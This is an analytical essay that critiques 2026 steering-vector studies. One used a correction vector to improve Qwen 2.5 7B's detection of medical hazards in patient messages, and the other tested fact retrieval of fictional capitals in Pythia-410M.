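In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a correction vector on a medical task. The models read 400 patient messages and had to recognise hazards that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. A physician wrote 200 of the messages, and the other 200 came from real patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme. Physicians judged 144 messages to be hazards and 256 to be benign.

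Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, the model detected 65 hazards and missed 79. It also raised false alarms on 40 benign cases.

Basu and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish hazards from benign cases using the model's activations. The best probe, at layer 23 of 28, had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it would score a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen benign case 98.2% of the time. They conclude that the model has near-perfect internal knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it.

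To close this gap, they subtracted the average layer-23 activation for the 79 missed hazards from the average for the 65 detected ones, then scaled the result to a length of one. They added this vector at the last token while the model generated text. The table compares this method with their others, some of which they tested on Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts.

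| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Similar vector at layer 22, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Correction vector, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 1 (Qwen) | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
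| Random vector, strength 5 (Qwen) | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Correction vector, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

At strength 10, the correction vector fixed 24 percent of the misses and broke 6 percent of the correct detections, a net gain of 15 cases. At strength 1, it did no better than a random vector. The researchers ran out of computing time to test a random vector at strength 10. At strength 5, the correction vector had a net gain of 10 cases and the random vector had a net loss of 6, so the direction probably matters.

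The vector could produce these results just by favouring one verdict. Every case used to build it was a hazard, so the correct verdict was the same for both groups in the subtraction. The groups differed in the verdict the model gave, and in whatever made some hazards easier to recognise. A constant push toward warnings could fix missed hazards, but results on the 144 hazards can't show whether it also causes false alarms, because a warning is always correct there.

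The 256 benign cases could show whether steering also causes false alarms, but the paper reports no steering results for them. If the vector turned benign verdicts into warnings at the same rate as it fixed missed hazards, the 216 benign cases that the model had judged correctly would produce about 52 new false alarms, compared with a net gain of 15 detected hazards.

The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from benign cases, so it may contain some information about danger. But a vector that made every message look more dangerous would also be similar to that direction. A stronger test would check whether the steered reply names the right hazard and the right action. An allergic emergency may need an ambulance, while a drug interaction may need a call to the prescriber, but the program counted a phrase recommending either action as a detection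 in both cases.

The evidence that the model knew the answers is also weaker than the AUROC suggests. Hazards made up 66 percent of the physician's cases and 6 percent of the real messages, so a probe that only recognised which set a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probes already reached 0.964 at the first layer measured, which suggests much of the signal was in the wording. If the model doesn't use this information to judge danger, the missed hazards may have a cause other than a failure to act on it.

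Many of the 79 misses may have been scoring errors, since a refined phrase list that also recognised advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider" reduced the number to 39. The researchers also sampled the baseline replies at random but always chose the most probable token under steering, so some verdicts might have changed even without the vector. They also tested the vector on the same hazards they had used to build it. The modest net gain is therefore weak evidence that steering repaired factual recall.

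### How close existing studies come

No published study seems to have run all of these checks on a vector built to correct factual errors. The related vector in *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) is meant to make a model recall a stored fact instead of copying a misleading statement from the prompt. According to its full title, copying is easier to induce than recall. A model may also stop copying without recalling the fact.

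*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) comes closest. Jang, Kim and Lee trained Pythia-410M on the capitals of fictional countries, always in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". The model then gave the right capital 99.5 percent of the time after "The capital of X is" but never after "- Capital of X:". It had learned the facts but could not retrieve them from the second form.

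The researchers built a vector by subtracting the last-position activation after "The value of X:" from the one after "The value of X is" and averaging the differences over countries. Neither prompt mentions a capital. Adding this single vector at layer 4 raised accuracy on "- Capital of X:" from zero to 92.1 percent across 300 different capitals. Making capitals in general more likely can't explain this gain, because without the vector the right answer rarely ranked first even among the 2,000 candidate capitals.

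To locate the failure, the researchers copied activations from successful prompts into failing ones. Copying the last-position activation restored the answer, but copying the activation at the country's name had no effect. Random activations of the same length did not restore the answer either. When the researchers removed the "value" direction from a vector built on the capital prompts, accuracy fell from about 94 percent to 1 percent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing it left accuracy at 94 percent, so that model apparently had other ways to retrieve the fact. A vector built from facts about birth years worked on the same principle and was almost as effective for capitals.

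This is good evidence that a steering vector can restore access to a stored fact. But the researchers created the failure through training, and the vector has much the same effect as changing the colon to "is", which raised accuracy to 94.8 percent. The researchers also didn't block attention to the country's name or ask questions that depend on the capital.

In the main experiment, each fictional country also had only one fact to retrieve, so the model never had to choose between a capital and a larger city. Training it on both would reproduce the confusion between Canberra and Sydney, while letting the researchers know exactly which facts the model had learned.
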